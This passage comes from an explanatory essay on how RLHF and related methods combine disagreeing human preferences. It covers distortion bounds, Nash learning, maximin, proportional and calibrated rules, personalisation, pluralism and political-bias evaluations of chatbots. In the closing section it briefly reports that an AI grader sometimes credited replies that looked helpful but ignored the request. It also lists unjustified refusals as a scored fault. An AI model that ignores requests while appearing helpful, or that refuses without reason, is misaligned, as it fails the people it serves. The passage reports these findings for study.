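The compromise overtakes family duty, although nobody has changed their mind, because it is now compared with one more answer that it usually beats. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that standard RLHF is sensitive to near-duplicates in this way. This matters for language models because they easily produce many versions of the same answer, so how often a model repeats a view can influence which view gets the highest score.

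Their solution gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, so adding a paraphrase barely changes the scores. The developer must still decide what counts as similar. An AAE reply and an SAE reply with the same meaning might be duplicates to someone studying political opinions, but not to a user who asked for a reply in AAE.

The Borda result also assumes that each response can have any score. A real reward model calculates all its scores with the same weights, so improving its fit to one comparison can worsen its fit to another. The model can even give the lower score to a response that everyone prefers. Earlier researchers proved this for simple linear reward models, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extends the result to some more flexible ones, including small neural networks of a fixed size.

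The failure occurs because fitting comparisons that are more common or involve larger differences between responses can make the model less accurate on others. A distinction that matters mainly to a small group, and so appears in few comparisons, might be lost in the same way. These proofs use specially constructed cases, so they don't show how often large reward models fail this way. Hollender and Kraiczy also find that carefully balanced comparison data can prevent the failure in linear models.

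### When a minority cares more

A comparison records which response someone prefers but not how much they prefer it. Suppose the 60% who choose family duty would be nearly as happy with the other answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, they value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5. The other 40% include people who left home to escape a parent, and they value A at 0 and B at 1. The average satisfaction is:

A: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.36

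B: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70

B is much better on average, but A wins 60% of the comparisons if everyone always chooses the answer they prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example about a chatbot that advises students on university applications. Most of its users are well off and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and seriously harms those who need the money.

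Noisy choices can reveal some of the missing information because, under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose almost at random when their preference is weak and consistently when it is strong. The sharpness of choice measures how reliably annotators pick the response they value more. It is a property of the annotators, whereas the developer sets the tilt strength.

| Sharpness | Majority member chooses A | Minority member chooses A | A's overall win rate |
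|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 0.7% | 38% |
| 10 | 73% | less than 0.1% | 44% |
| 20 | 88% | less than 0.1% | 53% |
| No noise | 100% | 0% | 60% |

B wins at sharpness 10 because the majority's votes partly cancel out, but A overtakes it at about 16. More reliable annotators can therefore lead to lower average satisfaction. Removing inconsistent annotators, as Ghafouri and colleagues did, could also remove evidence that some people hardly care which response they get.

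Noise doesn't solve the problem, because populations with very different feelings can produce the same win rates. A developer who sees that B won 56% of comparisons can't tell whether a minority cares deeply about B or a small majority mildly prefers it. Ratings would provide more information. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to people's true values by ordinary regression learns the average. But people may use a rating scale differently, so one person's 0.6 may not mean the same as another's.

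### How much satisfaction training can lose

In the example above, a policy that always gives A produces an average satisfaction of 0.36. The best achievable average is 0.70, about 1.9 times as high. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how large this ratio can become. Gölz et al. call the worst case a method's distortion, and a method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best average. They assume that each response has a value between 0 and 1 for each person, that everyone has the same sharpness β, and that the number of comparisons is unlimited.

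They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

The proof uses a small minority with strong preferences. Suppose β is 10 and about 4.8% of people value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.01. Every response then wins exactly half its comparisons. The special response has an average value of about 0.048, five times the average of about 0.0095 for each of the others, but the comparisons don't show which response is special. With many responses to choose from, any method will probably miss it.

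RLHF's distortion can exceed this minimum. When RLHF has no penalty for moving away from its starting policy, its distortion is at most the square of the minimum and, for large β, at least about β. Direct preference optimisation has the same distortion in this analysis.

| Sharpness β | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
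| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 |

The larger figures hold only if annotators are very reliable. At sharpness 10, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 would choose the wrong one about once in 22,000 comparisons, and at sharpness 5, about once in 150. Real annotators probably make more mistakes than that, although some of those mistakes come from misreading a question and are unrelated to how strongly they feel.

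Collecting more comparisons from each person doesn't remove the minimum for RLHF, because RLHF ignores who made each comparison. A method that tracks this could do better. Halpern and colleagues describe research in which, under certain assumptions, two linked comparisons per person are enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population. The time people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

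### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion by comparing policies directly instead of using scores. It looks for a policy that no other policy can beat. One policy beats another if, when one response is drawn from each, a random person prefers its response more than half the time. The chosen policy can't be beaten even by the policy with the highest average satisfaction, so its own average satisfaction can't be too far below that. With no penalty, this method is the same as maximal lotteries, a voting rule that calculates a probability for each option and uses those probabilities to choose one at random.

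This guarantee applies to the average person, and Nash learning can serve minorities worse than RLHF does. In the three-response nursing-home example, family duty beats each alternative by 55% to 45%, so Nash learning without a penalty would always choose it. RLHF at tilt strength 10 would nearly always choose the compromise, which is the minority's first choice. In the two-response example without noise, Nash learning would always choose A, and RLHF would nearly always choose it too at a high enough tilt strength.

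Nash learning mixes responses when majority preferences form a cycle. If one third of people rank three responses A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the rest C > A > B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. In this case, Nash learning gives each response a probability of one third.

Nash learning also handles exact copies well, since adding one doesn't change the total probability of an answer. Near-copies can still affect it.

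### Is RLHF as bad as the worst case?

In practice, developers penalize a model for moving away from its starting policy. Gölz and colleagues found that with this penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with sharpness, while Nash learning's distortion stays within the same smaller bound as without it.

In their example, which has three responses and a sharpness of 10, almost everyone values A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1. A tiny minority, say 2 people in 10,000, values B at 1 and the others at 0. Nearly all comparisons involve C, which easily beats both A and B. B does very slightly better against C than A does, because the minority reliably votes for B, so B gets a higher score than A. The starting model almost never writes C, and the penalty stops training from making C common. That leaves A and B, and the trained policy produces B even though A would give about 500 times the average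 satisfaction.

The majority loses out in this example, so high distortion doesn't always mean that a method has ignored a minority. The example also requires an extreme mismatch between the comparison data, where C dominates, and the starting model's outputs, where C hardly ever appears.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) responds by defending RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". Nika Haghtalab worked on both papers. The new paper analyses a version of RLHF that limits extreme scores and shows that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the comparison data and the starting model, not from disagreement between users. When each response is equally common in both, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. Otherwise, in a representative case, distortion grows roughly in proportion to sharpness multiplied by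 the logarithm of the largest mismatch. That logarithm is 2.3 if the largest mismatch is a factor of 10, and 6.9 if it is a factor of 1,000. The paper's plain-language summary therefore describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

This is a good reply to the exponential result, and developers can check how large the mismatch is. A company that collects comparisons of its own model's answers should have a fairly small mismatch. The mismatch could be larger when developers reuse a public dataset such as PRISM, whose answers came from 21 different models.

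Data about real preferences also suggest that the worst cases may be uncommon. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated individuals' preferences from their choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. They then calculated what would happen if a model followed randomly drawn people, as RLHF does in their theory when everyone contributes equally and chooses without noise. Average satisfaction was below the best possible, but only by a limited amount. The pattern behind their worst case, a small group with very strong preferences opposed by a majority with weak ones, did not generally occur. However, they inferred the strength of preferences from choices, and a few comparisons might not reveal a small group's unusually strong needs.

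A high average can still leave some people badly off. Suppose 90% of people value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 10% value them the opposite way. Always choosing A gives the highest possible average, 0.9, but the minority gets nothing. In the chatbot data, covering 2,387 people, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that both RLHF and the policy with the highest average satisfaction left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

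Nash learning has the same limitation. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that its guarantee covers the population as a whole but not the groups within it. They tested this by simulating one comparison per person from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. For each of six overlapping groups, one of which was the whole population, they divided the satisfaction the group could have had from its own best fixed policy by the satisfaction it got. For the worst-off group, this ratio averaged 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.12 under a policy that served all four coffees equally often. Nash learning raised average satisfaction in the whole population but lowered it for several groups.

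A second experiment used answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" In that experiment, the worst-off group did better with Nash learning (1.36) than with equal probabilities (1.74). Two of the six answers were false, so almost any training that made them less common would have helped. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the ratings by playing different kinds of people, so they are weaker evidence about human groups than the coffee data. In both experiments, a version of the training that accounted for group membership reduced the worst ratio to below 1.1.

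## Aggregation rules that give minorities more weight

A developer can also change the rule that combines people's preferences. In the two-answer nursing-home example, the 60% majority only slightly prefers A and the 40% minority strongly prefers B. If the model gives answer A with probability p, satisfaction in the two groups is:

Majority: 0.6p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.1p

Minority: 1 − p

| Rule | How often the model gives A | Majority's satisfaction | Minority's satisfaction | Average |
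|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise average satisfaction | 0% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Maximin | 45% | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Majority | 100% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |

The maximin rule chooses the policy under which the worst-off group does best. Here that policy satisfies both groups equally, because moving p in either direction would hurt one of them. Solving 0.5 + 0.1p = 1 − p gives p ≈ 0.455.

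People usually propose maximin to protect minorities, but this minority would do far better if the developer maximised the average. The model would then always give B, which leaves the majority worst off, at 0.5. Maximin takes 0.455 from each member of the minority to give each member of the majority 0.045. Maximin helps the minority more when both groups feel equally strongly. In the earlier example of a 90–10 split, maximising the average left the minority with nothing, while maximin would give each answer half the time.

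### Maximising average satisfaction

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, argue that the average is the natural goal when one policy has to serve everybody. Anonymous comparisons don't reveal that average, so a developer needs to know something about who made each one.

Even two comparisons linked to the same person help, because they show how much people's preferences vary. Shirali and colleagues use that variation to correct direct preference optimisation. In a small simulation, the correction moved the policy towards the one that was best on average.

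A developer who could collect much more information could ask a member of every group to judge every pair of responses, and then train only on the pairs where all of them agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judgments that remain reflect how strongly each group feels, so this method does not ignore minorities. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. Members of one choose A twice as often as B, and members of the other choose B eight times as often as A. When the two judges agree, they choose B four times as often as A, which reflects the second group's stronger preference.

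The method wastes data because it discards cases where the judges disagree, which would be 63% of them in this example. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, no method of this direct kind can use the disagreements and still reliably find the best policy. Their test with Llama-3-8B avoided the problem by drawing simulated judgements repeatedly until all three groups agreed, a process real annotators would not tolerate. The trained policy's ranking of responses then matched the true average in 71.7% of cases, compared with 67.4% for standard training.

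Shirali and colleagues therefore suggest a more practical method. The developer trains a separate reward model for each group, averages the scores, and uses the averages to relabel the comparisons before training the policy. This uses all the data but requires the developer to know the groups.

### Maximin training

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) first prove what they call an impossibility result, a lower limit on the distance between a shared reward model and the one that would best fit a particular group. The limit is higher for groups with more distinctive preferences, and it is proportional to the share of the data that comes from other groups. With two groups, it is 1.5 times as high for a 40% minority as for the 60% majority, and nine times as high for a 10% minority as for the other 90%. A second theorem extends the result to the trained policy, where a weaker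 penalty for moving away from the starting policy makes the limit higher.

The theorem shows that training on one reward model can't give every group its ideal policy, but neither can any other method that produces a single policy, so "impossibility" is a strong word for the result. Maximin also leaves both groups in the nursing-home example short of their ideals, at 0.545 instead of 0.6 and 1. The theorem is more useful for showing that errors are likely to be largest for small and unusual groups.

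**Finding the groups.** Developers often don't know which annotators think alike, so Chakraborty and colleagues infer it from their choices with a method called expectation–maximisation. The developer decides how many groups there are and starts with one reward model for each. The program then repeats two steps:

1. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that person's choices together.
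2. It retrains each reward model on the comparisons of the annotators assigned to it.

This needs a record of which comparisons came from the same person, but no demographic information.

**Training the policy.** At each step, the program calculates every group's average score under the current policy and updates the policy to raise the lowest. If the nursing-home model starts by giving each answer half the time, the minority scores lower (0.50 against 0.55), so the first updates make A less common. Once A falls below about 45%, the majority scores lower and the updates reverse direction, so the policy settles around that point.

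The first experiment used GPT-2 and film reviews. A simulated majority of 80% wanted positive text and the other 20% wanted short text. Standard training produced long positive reviews, while maximin training produced short positive ones. This was an easy test because a review can be both positive and short, and each group cared little about the trait the other wanted.

The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating annotators from two groups with different preferences. When the groups were equally large, a shared reward model predicted 70.4% of the second group's choices. When the first group was ten times as large, this fell to 42%, below the 50% expected by chance. Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies and had GPT-4 judge how often their answers beat those of the original model. The table gives the results for the second group, which was the minority in the uneven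 data.

| Pair of groups | Shared reward model, 10:1 data | Shared reward model, even data | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| Second | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| Third | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

The middle column is the fairer comparison for maximin, because Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have trained the maximin reward models on evenly split annotators. Maximin gains 2 to 8 points there, compared with an apparent 10 to 15 points over training on uneven data. The test had only 50 prompts, so each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points. The experiment also doesn't show whether the program could find a minority that makes up one eleventh of the annotators.

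In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (August 2026) ran a small controlled test of reward models alone. They simulated 60 raters who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers, and collected 971 comparisons from them. Sorting the raters into three clusters and training a reward model for each raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

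Separate models clearly helped, but a baseline below 50% is easy to beat. The clustering program also received the length of the responses each rater preferred, and much of the difference between the groups was in that preference. Gopinadh and colleagues describe one group as the majority, although they assigned 20 raters to each group. They did not train a language model on the scores.

**Group size.** The maximin calculation for the nursing-home example doesn't include the groups' sizes. If the minority made up 1% of the population instead of 40%, the model would still give A 45% of the time. Compared with always giving A, each person in the majority would lose about 0.055 and each person in the minority would gain 0.545, so the total loss would be about ten times the total gain.

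Defenders can reply that this is the purpose of the rule. Chakraborty and colleagues base it on the egalitarian principle that society should raise the satisfaction of whoever is least satisfied, and a person's claim to decent treatment doesn't shrink because few others share it. This argument is persuasive when the majority gives up as little as it does here, but less so if a tiny group can be satisfied only by an answer that nearly everyone else finds useless.

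Developers can also use a rule that falls between the average and the minimum. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compared training on the average, lowest or highest group score with a rule that adjusts the groups' weights during training. In one set of tests, the adaptive rule protected the worst-served group better than training on the lowest score did. This suggests that training only on the lowest score isn't always the best way to raise it. *APPA* (2026), which also uses adaptive weights, measures each group's satisfaction as an average over all test questions, so a group could appear well served while getting very poor answers on one subject, such as religion.

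A developer could get almost any result from maximin by choosing how to group annotators, perhaps without meaning to. If the developer groups them by age and every age group has the same 60–40 mix of opinions on nursing homes, each group's average satisfaction is 0.36 with A and 0.70 with B, so maximin always gives B. Grouping the same people by opinion gives A 45% of the time. Inferring groups from people's choices reduces this discretion, but the developer still decides how many groups to look for, and a small minority may end up inside a larger cluster.

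The usual reply is that somebody always makes this choice. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* discusses jury learning, a 2022 method that predicts each annotator's judgement and lets the developer decide whose judgements count and in what proportion. The method's inventors argued that no classifier can make every user happy, so "we have to make a choice". When a developer pools everyone's comparisons, the proportions depend on who was recruited. The need to choose is a good reason to publish the groups and test other divisions, but it doesn't make any particular division fair.

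**Comparing satisfaction between groups.** Maximin requires the developer to know which group is worse off, and Bradley–Terry scores can't show this because predictions depend only on the differences between scores. In the nursing-home example, adding 0.5 to both of the majority's scores would not change its predicted choices. But the minority would then appear worse off whenever the model gave A, so maximin would always choose B. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' scores avoids this problem. They therefore reject both maximin and Nash welfare. Nash welfare multiplies people's satisfaction instead of adding it, and is unrelated to Nash learning.

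A developer could make the groups comparable in several ways. If each group's favourite counts as 1 and its least favourite as 0, maximin gives A 50% of the time. If the developer instead minimises the largest shortfall from any group's best possible policy, A's share is only 9%. Choosing between these methods requires a judgement about fairness that preference data can't settle. Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

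**Misreporting.** If the developer asks for ratings, groups have a reason to exaggerate their dissatisfaction, because maximin favors whichever group seems hardest to please. Members of the majority could rate B at 0 instead of 0.5, which would raise A's share from 45% to 62.5%. The minority could rate even B at only 0.5. It would then never look better off than the majority, so the model would always give B.

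Standard training also rewards exaggeration, so the risk of misreporting is not a reason to keep using it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this is true even when annotators choose with Bradley–Terry noise, since someone who mildly prefers A can gain influence by choosing A every time. But exaggeration by a tiny group has little effect on a pooled average, while it can have a large effect on maximin, which ignores group size.

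### Population-proportional alignment

Proportional rules do take size into account. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, treat everyone with the same favourite response as a group and try to give that response a probability close to the group's share of the population. They set out four requirements, which social choice theorists call axioms:

- **Monotonicity:** if some people move a response up their rankings and nothing else changes, its probability must not fall.
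- **Pareto efficiency:** if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred one must be at least as probable.
- **Population-proportional alignment:** each group's favourite must get at least a fraction α of the group's share. If α is 0.5, the favourite of a 40% group gets at least 20%.
- **Population-bounded manipulability:** the probability a group can gain for its favourite by misreporting has a ceiling that depends on the group's size. The favourite can become certain only if the group is the whole population.

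Picking a random person and giving that person's favourite response meets all four requirements, with α equal to 1. RLHF and Nash learning without a penalty fail the last two, because a response with a tiny lead can get all the probability.

**Why pairwise data are not enough.** To follow the random-person rule, a developer has to know how many people have each response as their favourite. Comparisons don't always contain this information. Consider two populations choosing between the three nursing-home answers:

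| | Half the people rank | The other half rank |
|---|---|---|
| **First population** | Family duty > compromise > own life | Own life > compromise > family duty |
| **Second population** | Compromise > family duty > own life | Own life > family duty > compromise |

In both populations, every comparison splits 50–50, but the compromise is nobody's favourite in the first and the favourite of half the people in the second. A developer could not tell which population the annotators came from using anonymous pairwise data alone, however much of it they collected.

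This also limits how proportional any method that uses only pairwise win rates can be. Suppose there are M responses and every comparison is tied. At least one response must get a probability of 1/M or less, and that response could be the favourite of half the population. So no such method can guarantee an α above 2/M, which is 0.67 for three responses and 0.02 for a hundred.

Comparisons between responses put an upper limit on the share of people whose favourite is a given response. Those people will choose it over any alternative, so their share can't be larger than the response's lowest win rate. Kim and colleagues calculate this limit for each response and divide it by the sum of all the limits to get the response's probability.

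In the two-answer example, the limits are 60% and 40%, so the model gives answer A 60% of the time. In the earlier three-answer example, 55% of people put family duty first and 45% put the compromise first. The lowest win rates are 55% for family duty, 45% for the compromise and 0% for the own-life answer. They add up to 100%, so the model gives each answer in exact proportion to the share of people who put it first. In the same example, RLHF gave the compromise almost every time, and Nash learning always gave family duty.

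When all comparisons are tied, each of the three limits is 50%, so each answer gets a third of the probability. An answer that half the people like best therefore gets two thirds of its proportional share. Kim and colleagues prove that α is always at least 1 divided by the sum of the limits. The developer can calculate this lower bound from the data to judge how far to trust the result.

Kim and colleagues first tested the proportional method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Its recommendations had an α of 0.49, so every film got at least about half the probability that its share of fans would justify. RLHF and Nash learning both scored 0. But to represent people with unusual favourites, the proportional method had to recommend films that most people liked less, so people preferred its choice to a random film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF and 77% for Nash learning.

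A developer who finds this drawback too serious can adjust a setting that shifts probability towards the responses with the highest limits. At zero, the method is at its most proportional, and at very high values it always chooses the response with the highest limit. In the two-answer example, a setting of 10 would raise A's share from 60% to 92%. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can both guarantee every group some representation and always choose a response that beats all the others by majority vote.

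The evidence from language models is more limited. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on simulated people's favourite colours, chosen from ten. Their method reached an α of 0.088, compared with 0.0000 for direct preference optimisation, so at least one colour still got only about 9% of its proportional share. In tests with more ordinary prompts, GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences and sorted the responses into groups. The α rose from 0.38 to 0.50 for differences in style but only from 0.13 to 0.14 for differences in expertise. Kim and colleagues call these results initial evidence that the method can work at scale, and say proportionality remains hard to measure in a language model.

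**Misreporting.** With only two responses, a group gains nothing by lying under this rule. With more, the general ceiling on its favourite's probability is halfway between the group's share and 100%, which is 51% for a 2% group. The ceiling is usually lower. If the favourite gets only 10% of the votes in its worst contest, for example, the ceiling is about 9%. In the film data, misreporting raised the favourite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and less than 0.1 under a version of the proportional rule with the setting at 1.

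**Answers that people reject.** A proportional model gives the family-duty answer 60% of the time, including to people who left home to escape a parent. Those people may ask only once, and it doesn't help them that other users got the answer they needed. In the nursing-home example, the proportional rule gives the minority 0.40, less than maximin does, and also has a lower average. The rule also ignores how strongly people feel and what they would accept as a second choice. Kim and colleagues list lower-ranked preferences as future work.

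They defend mixing partly for its stability. If the model always gives the more popular answer, a change in support from 49.9% to 50.1% can take an answer from never appearing to always appearing. Under the proportional rule, the same change barely affects how often the answer appears. This is a good argument for mixing when a request has many acceptable answers, such as a request for story ideas. A user asking for advice about a parent would probably rather see both answers than one chosen at random.

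### Calibrated sets of reward models

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) represents disagreement with a small set of weighted reward models. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that prefer the first equals the share of annotators who prefer it. For example, if 60% of annotators prefer response A and 40% prefer response B, one reward model that prefers A could have a weight of 60% and another that prefers B a weight of 40%.

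This method needs neither demographic groups nor a record of who made each comparison. Several annotators must judge each pair, and the developer must keep the split instead of reducing it to a majority label. The first reward model is trained to match the observed splits. The second is trained mainly on the errors that remain, and the program then recalculates the weights. If 60% of annotators prefer A and the first model scores A higher, the set so far predicts 100% support for A, and this error pushes the next model towards B. The program continues until adding models no longer helps.

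Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set of reward models can be enough. The number needed for a given average squared error grows in proportion to 1 divided by that error. Finding a perfect set is computationally hard even for a single prompt, so their training procedure produces a good approximation instead.

Halpern and colleagues tested it on four datasets with Llama-3-8B. Two to four reward models matched the splits better than the best possible single model, and the improvement levelled off at around six. However, they counted a single reward model as predicting 100% support for whichever response it scored higher. A single model therefore couldn't represent a 60–40 split and was bound to do badly on divided questions. The models in each set ranked responses differently, which is better evidence that they had learned distinct preferences. The researchers compared these rankings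 instead of training a language model on each reward model.

A chatbot could use the finished set of models in three ways. It could show all their answers or merge them into one, choose the model that best fits a preference the user has stated, or pick a model at random according to the weights. Halpern and colleagues recommend the random method especially for creative work. It has the same drawback as the proportional rule, and they acknowledge that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested subjects.

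Small minorities may still be hard to detect. One of the datasets, MultiPref, has about four annotators per comparison, so only about 8% of its comparisons would include anyone from a 2% group. Pairwise calibration also can't recover people's favourites, because a set that matches either of the two tied populations described earlier would be perfectly calibrated for the other.

Halpern and colleagues worry that a set of reward models could include one with extreme views, and prove that such outliers can be removed without much loss of calibration. They judge whether a model is an outlier by how much more often it disagrees with the population than the best single reward model does. But a model that accurately represents a small minority will also disagree with most people, so this safeguard could remove the views the method is meant to preserve.

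The theorem also guarantees little when people are deeply divided. It limits outliers to half the weight only if every outlier disagrees with people more than three times as often as the best model does. In MultiPref, the majority averages 63%, so even the best model disagrees with at least 37% of judgements. Three times that is more than 100%, so no model would count as an outlier.

### Personalised models

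A developer can avoid much of the conflict by giving different users different answers. If everyone in the nursing-home example got the answer they preferred, the majority's satisfaction would be 0.6 and the minority's would be 1. The average would be 0.76, higher than under any single policy.

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that aggregation trains a model for an average user who may not exist. People who differ from the majority in several preferences at once, such as formality, detail and tone, get a model that suits them badly on all of them. Gârbacea cites a benchmark on which personalised models did 15% to 30% better than ordinary ones.

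The simplest technique is to put notes about a user's preferences into the prompt. A developer can also train a small adapter for each user, and Gârbacea cites a system that serves thousands of such adapters on one graphics processor. To learn from only a few of a user's choices, other methods assume that each person's preferences combine a limited number of common patterns. The program then only has to estimate the weight of each pattern in a user's preferences, as Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey of social choice.

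Gârbacea argues that personalisation helps minorities without making anyone else worse off. That is true only if the model predicts people's preferences well. If it got more than 13% of users wrong in each nursing-home group, average satisfaction would be lower than if everyone were given B. New users' preferences are the hardest to predict because the model has no data on them yet, so the developer still needs an aggregation rule to decide what they see.

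Personalisation also requires data that people may not want to share. Gârbacea warns that a system could infer political views, health problems or sexual orientation from ordinary preferences, and use information about someone to persuade them more effectively. A system that learns from how people write will also detect who writes in AAE, and language models have associated AAE with laziness and stupidity. It could therefore give AAE speakers simpler or less ambitious answers, as if they preferred them.

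Many critics worry that personalisation will divide people. Someone who values family duty might see only arguments for it, and people with different views would have less in common to discuss. Gârbacea replies that aggregated models narrow opinion too, citing a study in which heavy use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. This shows that aggregation has a downside, but not that personalisation would have a smaller one.

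The better reply is to limit what a model may personalise. Gârbacea proposes letting tone, length and level of detail vary freely while keeping facts and safety rules the same for everyone. Value-laden subjects would be partly personalised, with users able to see, correct and delete what the model has learned about them, and with some exposure to other views. These limits address much of the worry about style and facts, but they help less with value-laden subjects like the nursing-home question, because someone still has to decide how much of the other side each user should see.

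### Choosing between the rules

None of these papers compares all the rules on the same people and prompts, and most of their experiments use simulated annotators or small models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some of the links between these training methods and social choice theory as preprint-level work rather than settled practice. For now, a developer's choice of rule will probably depend on what information is available and which people most need protection.

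| Rule | What the developer needs to know | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| **Majority** | Which answer more people prefer | The majority |
| **Average satisfaction** | How strongly people prefer each answer, and how common each preference is | Minorities whose feelings are strong enough to outweigh their numbers |
| **Maximin** | Who belongs to which group, and how satisfied each group is on a common scale | The worst-off group, whatever its size |
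| **Proportional** | The win rate for every pair of answers | Groups with a shared favourite, roughly in proportion to their size, but less reliably when many answers compete |
| **Calibrated set of reward models** | How several annotators split on each pair of answers | People whose views are common enough to appear in the comparisons |
| **Personalisation** | What each user prefers | Users who share enough information for the model to judge their preferences correctly |

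## Deciding what a fair output is

A developer who has collected feedback and chosen a rule for combining it still needs a standard for judging the finished model's outputs and telling whether the training worked. Developers and researchers use several standards, and a model can meet one while failing another.

### Standards for dialect

Equal accuracy means the model answers as many questions correctly in AAE as in SAE. Developers can test it with matched pairs written by speakers, but they shouldn't look only at the gap in accuracy. Suppose one model gets 90% right in SAE and 85% in AAE, while another gets 80% in both. The second model meets the standard, yet AAE speakers are better off with the first.

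Equal judgement means both writers in a matched pair get the same rating or decision. Matched guise probing tests this, as does sending matched applications through a hiring system. The standard suits judgements of intelligence or reliability, but not every task. For example, someone who asks whether a letter follows the conventions of Standard American English (SAE) wants different answers for the SAE version and the dialect version.

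### Three kinds of pluralism

Contested opinions can't be checked against a correct answer, so they need other standards. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to represent people who disagree.

**Overton pluralism** means giving every reasonable answer to a question, usually within one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. On the nursing-home question, the response would cover family duty, the user's own life and the compromise of sharing the care. A tester lists the reasonable views on each question, then checks how many the response includes and whether it includes any unreasonable ones. An earlier system produced such responses by merging the outputs of several models, each representing a community. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large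 Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to write them directly.

**Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would. Testers compare the model's answers with people's survey answers, as Santurkar and colleagues did with OpinionQA.

**Steerable pluralism** means that a model adopts a particular view, value or group's perspective on request and represents it faithfully. People who hold the view can judge the output, or a reward model trained on their judgements can score it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalised models as a version of this.

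Sorensen and colleagues recommend Overton pluralism for advice, steerable pluralism for customised products, and distributional pluralism for simulating a population or trying out a survey.

### Even-handedness between political sides

OpenAI and Anthropic test something narrower, which is whether a model treats the American left and right alike. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, scored the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias. It looked for five faults:

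- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several are legitimate
- refusing to engage without a good reason

The worst bias scores for OpenAI's older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, where lower is better. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

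OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 1,000 were political, the estimate would allow for bias in up to 10% of the political ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares models' responses to 1,350 pairs of requests that the company wrote on 150 topics. Each pair approaches a topic from opposite sides, for example by requesting a persuasive essay for each side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two responses were equally detailed, engaged and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%.

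The comparison isn't quite fair to GPT-5, because Anthropic ran Claude with its usual system prompt, which told it to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can change the results appreciably. Claude also graded its own replies, but this is less of a concern because GPT-5 agreed with its even-handedness judgements 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar test agreed with each other only 85% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two models' grades differed most for Llama 4, and GPT-5 sometimes gave credit to replies that looked helpful but ignored the request.

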